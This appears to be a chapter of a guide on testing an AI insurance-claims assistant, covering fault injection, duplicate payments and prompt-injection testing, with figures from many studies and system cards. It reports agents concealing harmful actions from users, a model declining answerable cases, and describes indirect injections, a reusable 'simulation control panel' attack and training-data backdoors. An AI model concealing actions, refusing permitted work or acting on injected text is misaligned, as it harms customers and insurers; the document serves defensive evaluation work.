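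The reason for dividing by clean accuracy is to compare how much systems lose when they start from different levels. But a high ratio, like a small drop in accuracy, can belong to a poor system, as these illustrative scores show:

| | Clean claims | Damaged claims | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 92% | 69% | 0.75 |
| System B | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |

System B has the better ratio, but System A is right more often on both clean and damaged claims. An insurer that chose B for its robustness would get 15 more claims wrong per 100 damaged claims and 32 more wrong per 100 clean ones.

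The experiment by Cheng and colleagues had a similar result. On damaged documents and similar images, GPT-5.2 was right about 68% of the time and GPT-5.1 about 60%. The older model still looks more robust by its ratio, 0.986 compared with 0.911 for GPT-5.2, because its clean accuracy was lower to begin with (60.6% compared with 74.7%).

The ratio can improve when a system gets worse. If a new version of A fell to 80% on clean claims and stayed at 69% on damaged ones, its ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.86. The tester should therefore report both raw scores. Reporting scores for each kind of damage also helps. One open model that Cheng and colleagues tested kept an average of 89% of its accuracy on charts, tables and diagrams, but only 62% in the worst condition.

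### Silent errors and needless referrals

Two systems with the same score on damaged claims can still fail in different ways. A loud failure, such as a crash or an error message, shows that the claim needs attention and usually causes a delay for the insurer. A silent failure is a wrong answer that looks normal, so the insurer may make a wrong payment that nobody notices.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds in models that read bank cheques. The researchers, from the insurer John Hancock, trained several small models on about 3,000 artificial cheques. The smallest returned unusable output for 30.7% of the test cheques, a failure that ordinary software can easily detect. A larger model did very well on cheques like those it had trained on, but when given 400 Indian-style cheques, it returned the date "06/05/2024" for every one. All the training cheques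 were dated 2024. A format check would have passed all 400 answers, since each was a valid date, so a tester should also look for outputs that repeat suspiciously often.

Contradictions are especially likely to cause silent errors. Four of the six models that Sadowski and Chudziak tested were right on 89 to 97% of the clean tax cases. When a necessary figure was missing, these four almost never gave the original answer, and the strongest models declined to answer. When the facts contradicted each other, the four declined at most 15% of the time, and in 63 to 76% of cases they gave the original answer without mentioning the conflict. Even if that answer was right, the person relying on it wouldn't know that the file needed checking. Shi and colleagues also found that models rarely noticed conflicting data. They gave one point for a justified refusal and half a point for noticing the problem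 but answering anyway, and the best of eight models, GPT-5.5, scored 24%.

In one small experiment, models gave fewer confident answers when text was cut off. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports a test of four models on medical questions with half of the last message missing. Claude Opus 4.8 still answered confidently in 6% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 28%. The test used only 50 questions, so the 95% intervals are wide (2 to 16% and 17 to 42%), and the rates also depended on which model graded the answers.

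A separate check can catch many contradictions. When Sadowski and Chudziak asked the four accurate models only whether the facts were complete and consistent, the models flagged 75 to 83% of the contradictions they had mostly ignored while calculating. The researchers then added this check to all six models and withheld the answer whenever the check reported a contradiction. With the check, the models declined 70 to 83% of the contradictory cases and lost 0 to 5.1 points of accuracy on clean ones.

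That loss is a real cost, because an assistant that refers too many good claims leaves the handlers with the work it was supposed to save. Even without the check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to answer 16.5% of the clean tax cases, although all of them had answers. (It ran without step-by-step reasoning, and most of the answers it did give were wrong.)

The balance depends on how common contradictions are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 claims contain one, and that the check catches 75 of them but also refers 5% of the 9,900 clean claims. The insurer then gets 495 needless referrals, or 6.6 for each contradiction caught. If a referral costs €25 of a handler's time, catching one contradiction costs €165 in needless referrals. That is cheap if the alternative is paying €2,400 for an excluded leak, but most contradictions are probably harmless slips in a date, and the assistant would have decided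 many of those claims correctly anyway. A test made up only of damaged claims would not measure this cost, so the tester also has to count needless referrals of clean claims.

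## Testing failures of tools and other dependencies

An AI system can fail to process an error-free insurance claim if the policy database stops responding partway through. The database is a dependency, which is anything outside the model that the system needs to work. Real outages are too rare and unpredictable to test with, so testers deliberately cause errors, delays and wrong responses. Software engineers used this technique, called fault injection, long before language models.

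### A precedent from ordinary software

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five systems that store and process data across many computers and were built to survive the loss of a component. Some were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost service or data. In 92% of these, the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal, then handled it wrongly.

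The failures often followed an unusual sequence of events with particular inputs, which a tester would be unlikely to hit by chance. But nearly all of them took three or fewer computers to reproduce, and a tester can check error-handling code directly by triggering the error.

The claims assistant had the same kind of fault when its software detected the time-out but treated it as an empty list of exclusions. In an agent, the model often determines the response to an error, and that response may differ between runs. The percentages from 2014 therefore don't apply to agents, although the advice to test error handling still does.

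### Injecting a fault, step by step

The tester starts by listing the dependencies. For the claims assistant, these are the form reader, the policy database, the payment service, the company that runs the language model, and the network between them.

The next step is to decide how each dependency can fail. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard classification. In a timing failure, the reply comes late or never. In a content failure, the reply is wrong or unusable, such as an error message in place of a result. Either kind can be permanent (every call fails until someone repairs the cause), transient (the fault soon passes by itself) or intermittent (the fault comes and goes in bursts).

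Part of the insurer's fault profile might look like this, with illustrative entries:

| Dependency | Fault | Kind | Duration | Acceptable behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy database | No reply | Timing | One call | Try again, then decide as usual |
| Policy database | "Access denied" | Content | Until repaired | Refer |
| Policy database | Empty list of exclusions | Content | Bursts of a few calls | Refer |
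| Policy database | Another customer's policy | Content | One call | Notice the mismatch and look up again |
| Model provider | "Too many requests" | Content | Two minutes | Wait, then continue |
| Payment service | Pays, but the reply gets lost | Timing | One call | Check for the payment before trying again |

To produce these faults, the tester places a small program between the assistant and its tools, without changing the assistant's own code. The program normally passes calls and replies through unchanged, but at chosen moments it delays, drops or alters one. For the fault in the last row, the program must let the request reach a test copy of the payment service and then discard the reply. If it dropped the request instead, no payment would happen, and the tester would be testing a different fault.

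The same fault can do more damage at one step than at another. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped messages between agents cooperating on web administration tasks. In one set of 110 runs, they dropped a tool result while the agents were still looking things up. The agents received the data again later in 82 runs and succeeded in 74 of those, but they failed in all 28 others. When the researchers instead dropped the final handover of evidence, all 110 runs failed. An insurer should therefore test a database fault on both the first lookup and the last one before payment.

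The tester also has to log which faults were triggered. A fault in the payment service, for example, is never triggered if the assistant refers the claim, because it doesn't call that service. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that marks each injected fault in the same log as the agent's steps, so a tester can compare a faulty run with a normal one.

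Last, for comparison, the tester runs the same claim with the same settings but no faults, keeping the intercepting program in place in case it affects the results itself. A single pair of runs shows little, because a language model's output varies from run to run. When Seyedghorban and colleagues injected a one-second delay into the first model call of ChatDev, a group of agents that write software, runs took 48 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only about 14 seconds. A few very slow runs raised the average, and ordinary variation may account for some of the difference.

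### Why frequency is not enough

Suppose a claim needs eight tool calls, and each has a 5% chance of a fault, independently of the others (illustrative figures). The chance that the claim meets at least one fault is:

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

About 34% of claims involve at least one fault, even though 95% of calls succeed. If the assistant retries each failed call once, only 0.25% of calls fail both times, and the share of claims with an unresolved fault drops to about 2%.

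Real faults tend to cluster, however. Suppose all eight calls go to a database that is down for 5% of the day and otherwise works perfectly. Each call still has a 5% chance of failing, but the eight calls now nearly always succeed or fail together, so only about 5% of claims meet a fault. An immediate retry helps almost none of those claims. The 5% rate alone is not enough to tell whether retries would solve nearly all of the problem or hardly any of it, so a fault profile has to include how long each fault lasts.

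### Wrong values in the right format

Ordinary software can react to an error message, but a wrong value in the right format can cause a silent failure. If the database returns another customer's policy with every field filled in, the format check passes, nothing triggers a retry, and the model compares the kitchen claim with the wrong exclusions.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often such faults go unnoticed. They called a failure silent if the agents carried on without any immediate sign of trouble and then failed the task. Among failed runs with complete records, 76.2% were silent when part of a message was missing, and 26.3% when its content was altered. None were silent when the final evidence never arrived or missed its deadline. (These tasks could require evidence as well as a correct answer, so an agent could fail with the right answer.)

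The agents that Iannillo and colleagues tested also tended to keep working with bad data. In runs where the tools kept returning wrong values, the agents received 7.5 faulty replies on average, compared with 4.2 in runs where the tools kept returning errors.

Catching a wrong value requires checking the reply's contents. The insurer's software could compare the name and policy number in the reply with those on the form, and confirm that the policy was in force on the day of the damage. These checks would still miss a reply that gave the correct policy but left out an exclusion. If a tester injects that fault and no check catches it, the remaining protection is a limit on how much the assistant can pay without review.

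### The MCP-Injector study

Iannillo and colleagues built their fault profiles from public reports about tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software, whereas testers often invent theirs. They collected threads of bug reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 repositories and kept 57,240 threads after filtering. GPT-4o sorted these by the type and duration of the failure, and two researchers labelled 117 of them by hand as a check.

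About three-quarters of the threads described no failure. Of the failures in the profile, 71% were error messages, 19% were wrong or invalid values, and 10% were late or missing replies. About 91% were permanent. The profile shows how common each type of fault is among reported problems, but it can't show how often tools fail in daily use.

The researchers then built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and injects faults from this profile. They tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and the larger gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools. Each combination of model and framework attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions: without MCP-Injector, with it in place but idle, and with faults. That made 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, graded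 the answers.

| | MCP-Injector idle | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Average task-completion score, out of 10 | 8.08 | 3.23 |
| Runs completed, smaller model | 99.1% | 95.6% |
| Runs completed, larger model | 96.9% | 91.1% |

With faults, the average score fell by 60%, although the agents completed more than 90% of runs. Unfinished runs counted as zero, but they explain little of the drop, since the score fell by 57% even among tasks that the agents completed both with and without faults. A company that monitored only crashes and time-outs would therefore have missed most of the drop.

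Iannillo and colleagues measured what share of its fault-free score each model kept under faults, which is close to the robustness ratio discussed earlier. The larger and smaller models kept almost the same share. However, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.39 to 0.37, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large advantage for either model.

The design also gave better models little chance to outperform weaker ones. A run typically had one fault injected at its first tool call, and a permanent fault then affected every later call to any tool. If every call returned an error, even an excellent agent could not fetch the data, so the 60% drop largely measures how much the tasks depended on working tools. It shows very little about how agents handle short interruptions, since only 9 of the 1,905 faults triggered were transient or intermittent. Public bug reports lean towards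 permanent faults because people tend to report persistent, reproducible problems. The researchers therefore call their profile a stress profile.

The automated judge also scored responses differently from how an insurer would. It gave zero on every measure to an agent that reported it couldn't query its map tool and offered to try another approach. It gave 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task to an agent that never called its unit-conversion tool and worked out the answers from memory. The claims assistant needs nearly the opposite oracle, which would pass it for admitting the problem and referring the claim, and fail it for guessing the exclusions. The score of 3.23 therefore doesn't measure robustness in the sense used here, which counts a safe failure as a success.

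There were signs that the framework affected the results more than the model's size. Scores fell least in LangChain, a widely used framework. But agents in one of the other frameworks made many more tool calls and met 8.6 faults per run on average, compared with 2.3 in LangChain, so the experiment can't separate better error handling from lower exposure. With 25 tasks and two models from one family, the results may also not extend to other models. (Rabanser and colleagues found milder effects of tool faults, which a later section compares with these.)

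The records of the agents' reasoning may be more useful for designing an assistant. After an error, the larger model often guessed that it had formatted the request badly and tried again with small changes. Among the records they examined, the researchers found none in which the larger model worked out whether the fault was permanent or temporary. One agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

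### Two studies with shorter faults

In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), the faults were often temporary, and the agents did much better. The test has 20 tasks, such as booking the cheapest flight, and fault profiles at several strengths. In the medium profile, 15 to 20% of tool calls go wrong because of time-outs, rate limits (refusals after too many requests), incomplete replies, changed data formats or outdated data. Ordinary code grades the final state, such as the booking record. This avoids the errors of a language-model grader but only works for tasks with a definite end state.

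Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with time-outs alone and 93.75% with rate limits alone. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but each figure comes from only 80 runs, so the difference is 79 successes compared with 75. The Wilson intervals, about 93 to 100% and 86 to 97%, overlap. Gupta also noticed that agents hitting a rate limit tended to abandon the task when they could have retried, which testers can easily look for in other systems. The models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now well behind the best available.

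Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, compared ways of recovering from a fault. Their "self-healing" method first classifies the failure and then picks a remedy, such as waiting after a time-out or fetching fresh data after an outdated reply. They ran 100 invented tasks with faults on up to half of the tool steps:

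| Method | Success in the main test | With one recovery attempt | With five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 70.1% | | |
| Retry | 94.5% | 85.3% | 99.2% |
| Plan again from the start | 93.8% | 88.2% | 99.3% |
| Self-healing | 98.8% | 94.0% | 100% |

The last two columns come from a separate experiment with faults on 20% or 40% of steps. Matching the remedy to the fault helped most when there was only one chance to recover. With five chances, plain retries did almost as well, probably because the test redrew the faults for each attempt, so a fault rarely lasted. Most faults in MCP-Injector are permanent, so all five retries would usually have failed there.

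The main test also used fixed programs in place of a language model, and the same two people designed both the faults and the remedies. In a smaller test of 90 runs with a live model, retrying, replanning and self-healing all completed every task, so the advantage of self-healing has yet to appear in realistic use.

Babu and Agrawal also injected wrong but plausible values. Methods without a check on the content returned wrong answers unnoticed in 13 to 18% of completed runs, while self-healing with a check never did. But the check used the test's own success criteria, so it effectively had the right answers. An insurer has no such check for a new claim and should expect to miss some wrong values.

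Agents finished nearly every task in ReliabilityBench but lost most of their score in tests with MCP-Injector. The models, tasks and graders all differed, but the different types of fault could explain much of the gap, since an agent can recover from a short time-out with one extra call, but a permanent error leaves it without the data.

### Retries and fallbacks

A retry makes sense when a fault is likely to be temporary, and the surrounding software can usually identify such faults more consistently than the model can. An illustrative rule is to retry after pauses of 2, 4 and 8 seconds following a time-out or rate limit, but not to retry after "access denied". The pauses grow because retrying hundreds of claims at once can keep an overloaded database from recovering. Putting the rule in code also lets a tester check it in isolation, in line with the lessons from 2014.

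If all retries fail, the system needs a fallback, which is another way to complete the step or end it safely. The assistant could read a backup copy of the policy database, switch to a second model provider, or refer the claim to a person. Each fallback needs its own test. The backup may lack last week's policy changes. The second model may be less accurate than the first, so the team has to repeat the accuracy test with it.

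A fallback also fails if the same fault reaches it. Zhou and colleagues compared three arrangements of agents, one of which had a second route for sending evidence to the final decision-maker. Across all the faults they injected, that arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with about 3% for the two with a single route. The second route helped when the fault did not affect it. If the insurer's main and backup databases depend on the same login service, an outage of that service makes both unavailable, and a test that disables only the main database will not reveal the problem.

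### Paying a claim twice

Repeating a call that only reads data does little harm, but repeating a payment can cost money. Suppose the assistant orders the €2,400 payment, the payment service sends the money, and the network loses the confirmation. The assistant can't distinguish this from a request that never arrived. If it tries again, the company may pay twice. If it assumes the payment went through, the customer may get nothing. If it stops, a person has to find out what happened.

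The usual protection is to make the payment idempotent, so that sending the same order several times has the same effect as sending it once. The software gives each payment order a unique identifier and reuses it for every retry. When the payment service receives the same identifier again, it returns the earlier result and sends no more money. The identifier has to survive a crash, because a restarted assistant that created a new one would trigger a new payment. An identifier made only from the claim number and the amount would block a legitimate second instalment of the same size.

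Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this kind of protection on software that adds alerts, updates support tickets and changes the status of cases. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses, without using a live model, through a fully protected version and three simpler ones, and made the software crash or lose replies at chosen points. In 200 trials where crashes and repeated requests could make an action happen twice, each simpler version repeated the action in 117 trials and the full version in none. In 100 trials with lost or late replies, each simpler version repeated it in 66 and the full version in none.

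The figures 117 and 66 are not rates to expect elsewhere, because the mix of actions determined the total. In the trials with lost or late replies, the simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update. They never repeated a change of case status, because the receiving system accepted that change only from a particular earlier status. An insurer could add a similar guard by having the payment service reject any order for an instalment already marked "paid".

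Preventing duplicates does not establish whether the action happened at all. Xu switched off reconciliation, the step in which the software checks with the receiving system after a failure. No action happened twice, but in all 100 trials with a crash just after the action, the software could not determine whether it had taken place. With reconciliation on, the software resolved all 100. An assistant with idempotent payments but no reconciliation would therefore avoid paying twice but leave some customers' claims unresolved.

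The protection slows the system down. On a Windows machine, the full version handled 3 actions a second, while the simplest handled about 21. Three a second is about 260,000 a day, which would be enough for most insurers. The full version also would not mark an action as complete unless it could save a record of it, so when Xu made record-saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. The study is a preprint by one researcher, who built both the software and the system that received its actions, and all the trials reuse the same 24 cases. It is good evidence that the mechanisms work as designed, but it doesn't show how often duplicates occur in practice.

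For its own test, the insurer can let a payment go through, discard the confirmation, and count the payments in the payment service's records, because the assistant's log may show one payment where the service made two. The tester should then repeat the test, this time dropping the request before it reaches the service. An assistant that assumes every payment succeeded will pass the first test, but in the second the customer will never get the €2,400.

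## Testing resistance to deliberate manipulation

An attacker chooses the claim, the wording and the moment, whereas a database failure affects whichever claim is in progress. A cybersecurity test therefore starts with a threat model, a written description of who might attack, what they want, what they can reach and how many attempts they have. Without one, a result such as "the assistant resisted 99% of attacks" has no clear meaning, because a bored teenager and a professional fraudster would attack very differently.

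### Who might attack the claims assistant

The insurer's threat model might include these attackers (all entries are illustrative):

| Attacker | Goal | What they can reach | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Payment for excluded damage | Their own claim form and attachments | A few a year |
| Repair firm | Payment of inflated invoices | Its reports in many customers' claims | Hundreds a year |
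| Outsider | Customers' personal data | The public upload page | Thousands, until someone blocks them |
| Employee | Payments to a friend | The assistant's instructions and training data | Few, but with inside knowledge |
| Intruder at a supplier | Control of many companies' systems | The model or a tool before the insurer receives it | One may be enough |

The repair firm is easy to overlook. Its text enters the claims of honest customers, who may never read it closely, and the firm can try a new wording with every job. It also learns which invoices the insurer paid, so it can keep the wordings that worked. A customer has similar access but far fewer chances, since a tenth claim in one year would attract attention regardless of its wording.

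Each kind of attacker calls for separate tests. If an insurer's AI assistant withstands everything a customer can put in a claim form, the insurer still doesn't know what an employee with access to the assistant's instructions could do.

### The main kinds of attack

Some attacks happen before the assistant handles its first claim. The America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, uses the term "model poisoning" for sabotage during training and "agent hijacking" for taking control of an agent already in use. One way to poison a model is through its training data. If the insurer trains its model further on old claims, an employee could add false ones in which a certain firm's invoices are always approved. The model might then behave normally until that firm's name appears. This hidden response is called a backdoor, and an accuracy test will probably miss it because few ordinary claims contain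 the name that triggers it.

Someone can also tamper with a finished model by altering the file on its way from the developer to the insurer. The insurer can check that its copy is identical to the developer's, but this doesn't help if an intruder has already altered the developer's copy.

Other attacks use the system's inputs. An adversarial example, such as a subtly altered photo of a damaged floor, makes the model misjudge the damage without giving it instructions. A prompt injection, like the white text in the kitchen claim, contains instructions. Direct injections come from the person using the system, and indirect ones arrive in material that the agent reads for its job, such as an email, a web page or the plumber's report. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a 2025 competition in which indirect injections had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with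 5.7% for direct ones. The claims assistant spends most of its time reading other people's documents, so indirect injection is the greater concern.

In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to get information out of the system, such as another customer's details, the assistant's confidential instructions, or enough of its answers to train a copy of the model.

Finally, the software around the model can have ordinary weaknesses, such as a guessable password on the policy database. A thief who can log in to the payment service doesn't need to manipulate the language model. The insurer therefore still needs conventional security testing, which covers these weaknesses. (EU law names several of the attacks above, as a later section explains.) The published tests discussed below all concern prompt injection, so good results on them don't show that a system resists other kinds of attack.

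### Running the attacks

Much of the current method for testing agents comes from AgentDojo, a test that researchers at ETH Zurich built. It has four simulated settings (office work, travel, a workplace chat service and banking), each with its own tools. Every scenario combines a legitimate task from the user with a harmful task hidden in the data the agent reads. The test measures both how useful an agent is and how well it resists attack, according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a guide to running the test.

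A tester at the insurer could follow the same pattern, starting with a forbidden outcome that software can check for. In the kitchen claim, this would be a payment order for damage the policy excludes. Another could be a message to someone else that contains a customer's details.

Testers run the attacks on an isolated copy of the system, because a successful attack on the live system would do real harm. The copy needs invented customers, a payment service that records orders without moving money, and no connection to outside systems.

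The tester should also run each claim several times without the attack, because some of the wrong payments may be ordinary accuracy failures.

As in an accuracy test, the tester checks the payment records as well as the assistant's reply, because the assistant may write that it ignored some suspicious text even though it issued the payment.

As in a robustness test, a system that referred every claim would get a perfect score, so the tester also has to measure how useful the system is in normal use with its defences switched on. The simplest way is to repeat the accuracy test. If a new filter lowers the attack success rate but also reduces accuracy on honest claims from, say, 92% to 88%, the insurer can decide whether the protection is worth the extra mistakes.

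The tester should also include attacks hidden in honest customers' claims, because a defence against manipulation can create a new way to make the service unavailable. For example, if a filter rejects every claim with suspicious text, a hostile repair firm could block its own customers' payments by adding such text to its reports.

### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with a $40,000 prize pool. 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The models worked as agents that called tools, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen.

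In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains the attacker's text. The attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they controlled only part of one document and could not send a follow-up after seeing the agent's response.

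Software checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then judged the agent's final reply, including whether it concealed the attack from the user. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks. Results for the most and least resistant models were:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

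These rates are lower than an insurer would calculate because they include only attacks in which the assistant also concealed the harmful action in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but concealed it in only about half of those. An insurer would count all 16%, because it loses the money whether or not the assistant mentions the payment.

The 0.5% rate also measures how hard it is to find a working attack, not how often that attack works when reused. On average, participants needed about 200 attempts for each success against Claude Opus 4.5. But when the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, the attacks worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. Since a fraudster can reuse a text that works, the rerun rate is closer to the worst case that a security test is meant to find.

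Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind, because real attackers usually know less about the agent. That is reasonable with respect to knowledge, but more skill or time could still have produced higher success rates. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout the competition, with no sign that more time would have stopped helping. Most of the models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not apply to the same models when they use it.

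The competition's 8,648 successes represent fewer than 8,648 separate weaknesses. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but one participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks, which told the agent it was in a simulation with a control panel and worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times. An insurer's tester should therefore group similar attacks before reporting how many weaknesses the test found.

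### Why a fixed list of attacks goes stale

A static test runs a saved list of attacks, so it takes few resources and is easy to repeat. But developers can train their models against the same or similar attacks, while real attackers move on to others.

This happened quickly to one list, the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. The 2025 competition mentioned earlier produced over 62,000 successful attacks from about 1.8 million attempts, and the organisers built the benchmark from a selection of them. At the time, ten tries per target brought the success rate close to 100% for most models. By July 2026, Anthropic had retired the benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests for the same reason.

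An adaptive attacker studies the system and changes the attack in response. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards institute NIST, measures the difference this makes. CAISI staff used AgentDojo to test an agent built on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted the existing attacks better than most models. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

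Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside, so that an attack could not score well by fitting one task. The strongest succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The agent was the same throughout, so an insurer that ran only the saved list would have thought it far safer than it was.

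Defences, like models, need to be tested against deliberate attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) describes a competition in which people attacked ten models and five defences in AgentDojo scenarios. An attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, which is harder to achieve than just derailing the agent. Dziemian and colleagues cite this work as evidence that adaptive attacks easily get past defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

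Test results also depend on where a list of saved attacks comes from. When Dziemian and colleagues tried saved attacks on other models, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on the rest of the competition's models. Those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers published 95 attacks on Qwen, choosing ones that hadn't worked on any closed model (one available only through its developer's service). An insurer that downloaded this list and tried it on one of those closed models would probably see a success rate near zero, mostly because of how the researchers chose the attacks.

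Saved attacks are still useful for comparing versions. If one that failed last month succeeds today, the tester has found a regression within minutes. But if they all fail again, the tester has learned little about new attacks and still needs someone to look for them.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

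1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A rate that looks small for one attempt therefore becomes a 63% chance for a repair firm that sends in 100 reports.

Now suppose that a tester makes 100 attempts and none succeeds. The true rate could still be above zero. To find how high it could plausibly be, the tester looks for the rate *p* at which 100 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.03

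If an attacker fails in all 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. For larger tests, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts. The limit applies only to the attacker tested, because a more skilled one may succeed much more often.

Real attempts are rarely independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. For a single-attempt rate of 4.7%, the formula gives 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. CAISI found a similar pattern when it repeated attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula gives almost exactly 100%.

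The formula's estimate is too high because the scenarios, like the coding tasks discussed earlier, vary in difficulty. Imagine 100 scenarios in which 1% of all attack attempts succeed. If attacks always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 99, 100 attempts on each will break only one. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success in every scenario, 100 attempts on each will break about 63. The estimate can also be too low, because an adaptive attacker learns from failed attempts and may have a better chance on the fiftieth than on the first.

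A tester should therefore report two rates, the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model in July 2026, does this for Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts on each scenario. With step-by-step reasoning on and no extra safeguards, the results were:

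| | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |

Attacks succeeded on nearly the same share of attempts in both tests, but the underlying problems differ. In the coding test, about 45 successes were spread over a third of the scenarios, which suggests a general weakness. In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from a single scenario, where the attack worked on about one attempt in 13. The system's developers could start by examining what was unusual about that scenario.

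Even together, the two rates don't show how much harm each successful attack would do. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The theft succeeded less often than average, but a company would still worry about it more. The claims tester should likewise report forbidden payments and leaks of customer data separately.

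### What the 2026 system cards report

Developers now publish many such figures, but they are hard to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI both used attacks from Gray Swan's competitions and reported the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| | Number of attacks | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 1,130 | 2.0% | 20.0% | |
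| OpenAI, September 2026 | 1,810 | | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Differences between the tests may explain part of Opus 5's roughly fourfold advantage in resistance over Astra in the table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used a larger set of attacks, including some from a later competition. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both rows and did worse in OpenAI's test, so the larger set may be harder. The safeguards may also have differed, because Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services without knowing which protections were active.

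OpenAI's internal results look better than its external ones. Its card reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for the previous model. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. Astra's training had therefore included similar attacks, and a different attacker might succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages measure how often attempts succeed in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

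Anthropic's coding result raises a similar question. Shade had refined its attacks against earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5 in the same scenarios. CAISI's success rate rose from 11% to 81% when it wrote attacks for the model under test, so an attacker trained on Opus 5 might succeed more often than 0.56% of the time. Anthropic had planned a programme in which outside researchers would attack Opus 5 directly, but was still setting it up when it published the card.

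The most striking result was for agents that use a web browser. Anthropic tested 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, using attacks by professional testers. It ran the models alone and then with "auto mode", which checks incoming text for injected instructions and blocks dangerous tool calls. With step-by-step reasoning on, the successful attempts were:

| | Model alone | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
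| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |

The safeguards deserve most of the credit, although The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives much of it to the new model. The older Opus 4.8 did almost as well with auto mode, allowing one successful attack in 1,290 attempts. Even with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, attacks could still work in up to about 2.3% of similar ones. Anthropic doesn't say whether the professional testers developed their attacks against auto mode, and an attacker who had studied it might find a way past both checks.

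A model's resistance to attack in one use may not predict its resistance in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all attacks in a restricted coding environment, even when attackers had 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The insurer's assistant reads scanned reports and calls a policy database, so the results from these two settings don't predict how well it would resist attack.

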